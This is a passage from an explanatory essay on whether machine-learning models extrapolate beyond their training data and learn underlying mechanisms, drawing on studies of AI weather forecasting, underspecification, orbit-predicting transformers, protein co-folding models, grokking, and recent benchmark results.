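All versions of FourCastNet had the same design, so their success or failure depended on whether the training data included strong storms. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, describe this as a general strategy in machine learning, in which developers collect enough data that the model no longer has to predict beyond the range the data cover. The same effect appears on a small scale in economic data, where the gap between theories and fitted methods narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead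 of one.

More training data helps only if it covers the right kind of case. The training data for the FourCastNet version without strong tropical storms still included many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. These did not help it forecast strong tropical storms, because storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air and have different wind patterns. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, although the versions that relied on them were usually less accurate than the one trained on all the data.

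A local record is a weaker test of extrapolation than a storm stronger than any in the whole training set, because a global model may have been trained on similar conditions from other places. Zhang and colleagues defined records separately for each place and month, but a July temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. They mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar extremes had occurred elsewhere.

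Simulations can supply examples of events that are missing from the historical record. Zhang and colleagues suggest training AI models on extremes from physics-based climate simulations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data as one possible use for such storms.

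A real storm might be an ordinary case for an AI model trained on simulated storms of the same strength. But trust in its forecast would depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which nobody has checked against a real storm of that kind. If the simulation is based on physical equations, theory still supports the extrapolation, even though a fitted model makes the final forecast.

### What the comparisons can show

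The theory-based models in these studies also depend partly on data. Physics-based weather models use simplified formulas for clouds and turbulence, and modellers adjust the numbers in those formulas to match observations. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from experiments with lotteries, so its form already reflects data much like the data in the transfer study. When such a model predicts well in new conditions, earlier fitting may be part of the reason.

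The AI weather models depend on theory too. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, which fills in places and quantities that nobody measured. Most AI forecasts also start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. Their success shows that a fitted model can forecast better than the equations from the same starting point, but it doesn't show that forecasters could do without the equations.

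Researchers also chose the new conditions, and a different choice can change which model does better. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang pointed out that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. Sun and colleagues removed all cyclones of Category 3 and above from the training data, so their model had to extrapolate a long way to forecast Category 5. Removing fewer categories might have produced a smaller failure. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only storms that really formed, so their test doesn't measure how often an ensemble predicts a cyclone that never forms.

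Chance in training can also affect how well a model extrapolates. Kutz and colleagues trained the same network 1,000 times, starting from different random weights, on noisy points from a wave added to a sloping line. They trained it on points between x = 20 and x = 40 and tested it from 0 to 50. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well, but their typical error on the test ranged from 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A researcher who reported only the best run could therefore make a method's error look less than half its average.

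Even a large set of successful transfers justifies the next one only if the new conditions resemble those already tested. Andrews and colleagues calculated their forecast ranges by assuming that the next group of people comes from the same source as the earlier groups, or from one that differs by a known amount. They note that predicting the effects of a new policy or railway does not fit this assumption if there is only one before-and-after case. It would take many such cases from a common source, which a government considering an unprecedented tax does not have.

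## Whether trained networks learn the mechanism or only the pattern

A network might learn a theory by fitting data. If training on past weather taught a network the laws that govern moving air, we could trust its forecast of an unprecedented storm as much as one calculated from those laws. But we would still need a way to tell this network from one that had learned only how past storms usually develop. Accuracy on held-back examples isn't enough, because both networks may do equally well on them.

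### Equal test scores, different rules

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-back examples from the same source. Which rule the user gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as a network's random starting weights.

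Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, S of N people are still susceptible and I people are infected. The number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only this difference, and many pairs of values give the same one:

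| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 1 day | 0.2 | 1.5% |

Both forecasts use the correct equations, so underspecification can affect a theory with fitted parameters as well as a flexible curve. But D is the length of time patients stay infectious, so doctors can estimate it by observing patients, without using the case counts.

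Purely predictive rules can have similar errors in one population and very different errors in another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear rules that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually keep one from each cluster, and the 1,000 rules differed only in which variant they used from each. The rules had similar errors on new British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their errors differed far more from rule to rule among participants the study classed as "non-British". The rules' rankings by error in the two groups were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings.

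Choosing the smallest exact fit does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues analysed several such fits, each built on an independent set of random features. The fits had the same error on new data from the source distribution, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one fit, roughly tripled that fit's error and barely affected another's.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same deep network design several times with small changes, such as a different random starting point. They checked that accuracy on held-back examples stayed about the same, then ran *stress tests*, which examine behaviour that ordinary testing misses. A stress test might compare groups of patients, use corrupted images, or alter one detail that should not change the answer. They found signs of underspecification, where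 networks with similar test accuracy behave differently under stress tests, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

Underspecification differs from the case in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. One skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the most accurate rule for data from that source had to use them. When a procedure is underspecified, a rule without the flaw would score just as well, but nothing in the training favours it. Better inductive biases could then improve behaviour in new conditions without reducing accuracy on data like the training set.

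To find out whether a network has learned the mechanism or only the pattern, researchers need cases in which the two lead to different predictions, or a way to examine the network's internal calculations.

### Orbits with and without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times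 smaller than if it had predicted that the planets would not move.

To reveal the network's inductive bias, the researchers then trained it a little further on examples of gravitational force and examined how it filled in the rest. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues summarised the network's predictions with *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

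A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore supplied two force values from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. But the simple method received the distances directly, while the network had to extract them from a sequence of positions. The result is good evidence that the network had no force law it could apply to a new task. It does not show that the network needed one for its original task, because the simulations left out the planets' pull on each other, so an ellipse was enough to predict each path.

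Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks seem to have retained about as much information about the board as they needed to predict moves.

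Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Then they measured how well a linear formula could recover different quantities from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

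| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Basic mechanics suggests why. Over a short time step h,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × h²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force. Given a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The network with the longer record predicted more accurately because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. A researcher choosing between them by accuracy on held-out orbits would therefore have picked the one with the poorer representation of force.

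The researchers used theory when they limited the network to two positions, since they knew that Newton's equations require only a position and a velocity. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass. The suns' masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' data, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the force. Liu and colleagues speculate, though they did not test this, that only the force-based network could predict motion under radically new conditions. For example, if a second star passed by, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, but the force law would still hold for each pair of bodies.

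### How much theory the designers supplied

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did recover the law of gravity in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, using a network with much more physics built in. Their data were the motions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of data and kept another three years for checking.

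The network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies from their relative positions. The researchers built in Newton's third law by making the forces between the two bodies equal and opposite. They built in his second law by dividing the total force on each body by an adjustable number, which acted as the body's mass, to get its acceleration. The network had to learn each body's mass and how the force depends on distance and mass.

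The network's estimates of the masses were wrong by about 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies with little influence on their neighbours, because the masses of such bodies barely affect the data. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated forces. The search tried more than a hundred million formulas, and Newton's had the best balance of accuracy and brevity. When they replaced the learned force with that formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

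The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's path for the Earth began to drift after several months, while the formula with the new masses did as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. Lemos and colleagues attribute this to the search's strong preference for simple formulas. That preference clearly improved prediction here, although the researchers had first set up the problem so that the correct formula was short.

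| Study | Structure supplied | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Positions in order, divided into bins | A different wrong force law for each sample |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 positions | Numerical coordinates | The dimensions of the ellipse |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 positions | Numerical coordinates and a very short record | The force |
| Lemos and colleagues | Forces between pairs, Newton's second and third laws | The law of gravity and the masses |

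The positions that Lemos and colleagues describe as observations came from a NASA system that calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to observations. The weather records used to train AI forecasters similarly contain the output of a physics-based model. The result therefore shows that the method can extract a law from data generated with that law, which is a weaker achievement than finding one in raw telescope readings.

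We also need to know where a recovered formula holds. Lemos and colleagues say that theirs can model galaxies, while the network works only for inputs like its training data. But the stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than Newton's law predicts from the matter astronomers can see. Most astronomers explain this by unseen matter and a few by a different law of gravity, the same two explanations Le Verrier had to choose between for Mercury's orbit.

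### Proteins with the binding site removed

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the attached molecule together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports a 93.2% success rate for AlphaFold 3 on a standard benchmark when the user specifies the pocket. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) puts the figure for a traditional physics-based program at about 60%.

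Masters and colleagues tested whether the newer models respond to the forces that hold a molecule in a protein's binding pocket. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, which carries energy in cells. They changed the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, so that the pocket could no longer hold it or had no room for it, and ran four co-folding models on the altered protein. To check whether the changes would have this effect, they also used physical equations to simulate the atoms' motion and estimated how often the ATP would stay attached.

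| Change to the pocket | ATP attached in the simulation | Position predicted by the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket |
| Gripping side chains removed | 42% | In the pocket, much as before |
| Pocket filled with bulky groups | 0% | Fully inside in two models, drawn towards it in the others |
| Amino acids replaced by dissimilar ones | 0% | In the pocket, much as before |

Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. But removing the side chains is not a strong test, since the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay attached anyway. The other two changes provide stronger evidence, because ATP should not have bound at all after either of them.

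CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein complex outside the training data. Three of the four models predicted the original position correctly and kept predicting nearly the same position after every change. The researchers also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. After each change, the molecule stayed in place in more than half of the complexes the model had originally predicted correctly.

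The models did respond to some changes in the attached molecule. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose, which make it bulkier and weaken its bonds with the protein, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it away after the first addition. Masters and colleagues treat this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the first methyl group reduced the probability of binding only from 91% to 81%, and the second reduced it to 6%. Moving the molecule in the right direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the forces involved.

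Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Most of these models use related protein sequences and known structures as input, and much of that input stays the same when eleven amino acids are altered, because the protein still has the same closest relatives. Related proteins in nature usually bind similar molecules in similar places, so a model can score well on natural proteins by relying on their similarity to known relatives. A drug designer who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from working needs a model that responds to the mutation itself.

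### An algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer had learned a general method for adding two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

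The network's method treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with school trigonometry:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score based on

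cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score equals 1, its highest value, when c is the correct answer. One frequency does not separate the answers clearly. For k = 14, a wrong answer 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, their scores add up to 5 for the right answer, 13, and 1.4 for the wrong answer 21.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's calculations. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the unaltered network. These results are much stronger evidence of a mechanism than accuracy alone, because they show that the network's answers depend on the proposed steps.

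They could also follow the method as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the trigonometric method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy then rose suddenly as the memorised answers faded. Memorising and calculating both fit the training pairs exactly, but calculating needs smaller weights, and the researchers had penalised large ones. Without that penalty or some other regularisation, the network never generalised. This example supports the interpolation school's claim that a preference among exact fits can produce good predictions, and it shows which rule the penalty favoured.

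Later work supports the idea that the two solutions compete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this account correctly predicted new behaviour, including *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when researchers continue its training on too few examples. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations to study whether different networks learn the same algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding that even for addition, transformers use one of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza", so networks can get every answer right and still use different algorithms.

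*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda's network as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network did learn a principle that covers every pair in its task, but the task uses only the numbers from 0 to 112, and the network cannot take 113 as an input. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network. Larger models may not rely on a single principle. Vafa and colleagues cite research that found a language model doing arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics.

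### Principles that apply without bound

In *Learning Model Successors*, Chang and Bisk (2025) propose a more demanding standard, *inductive generalisation*. A learner meets it by using finitely many examples to infer a principle that applies without upper limit. Their example is counting. Children first learn "one", "two", "three" and "four" as separate facts, then realise that adding an object always raises the number by one. After that they can count collections larger than any they have seen.

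The standard concerns difficulty, which can differ from length. When checking whether brackets are balanced, the string ()()()() is long but easy, because no bracket lies inside another. The shorter string (((()))) is harder, because the learner has to keep track of four open brackets at once. A recurrent network whose numbers have limited precision has finitely many internal states, so at some depth of nesting it must run out, however many examples it has seen.

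Chang and Bisk blame the way networks learn, and argue that more data, larger models and more computation will not solve the problem. They propose a second level of learning that looks for the pattern leading from each model to the next in a series trained at successive levels of difficulty. Their argument is strongest for a network that must answer directly. A language model that can write and run a program can avoid the limit, because a few lines of code can count brackets to any practical depth.

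The network trained on modular addition does not meet this standard, because its task has no larger cases. Newton's formula does, because it gives a force for any masses at any distance. But a principle can apply without bound and still be wrong in some cases, as Newton's is for Mercury's orbit. Mathematics guarantees that the principle behind counting continues to hold, but a principle about the physical world has no such guarantee, and meeting Chang and Bisk's definition does not provide one.

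### Current general-purpose models

Vafa and colleagues also gave their orbital task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, but was not told that those ten numbers were forces. Most predictions for the other times were poor, even though the models' training data included plenty of text about Newton. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models are much better at finding rules in unfamiliar settings.

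ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve all the environments and that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

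These scores are strong evidence that current systems can work out rules nobody has given them. They are only indirect evidence about supervised learning, because developers also train the systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, and the systems can reason at length and test their guesses before they settle on an answer. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also shows how much scores depend on the setup around the trained network.

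*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question. The drop could mean that the models relied on superficial patterns, because a model that had learned what the variants have in common should not be affected by the changes between them. But a model that slipped at random on 3% of its answers would also get five in a row right only 86% of the time, so the drop alone does not show this. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that many came from misreading a picture.
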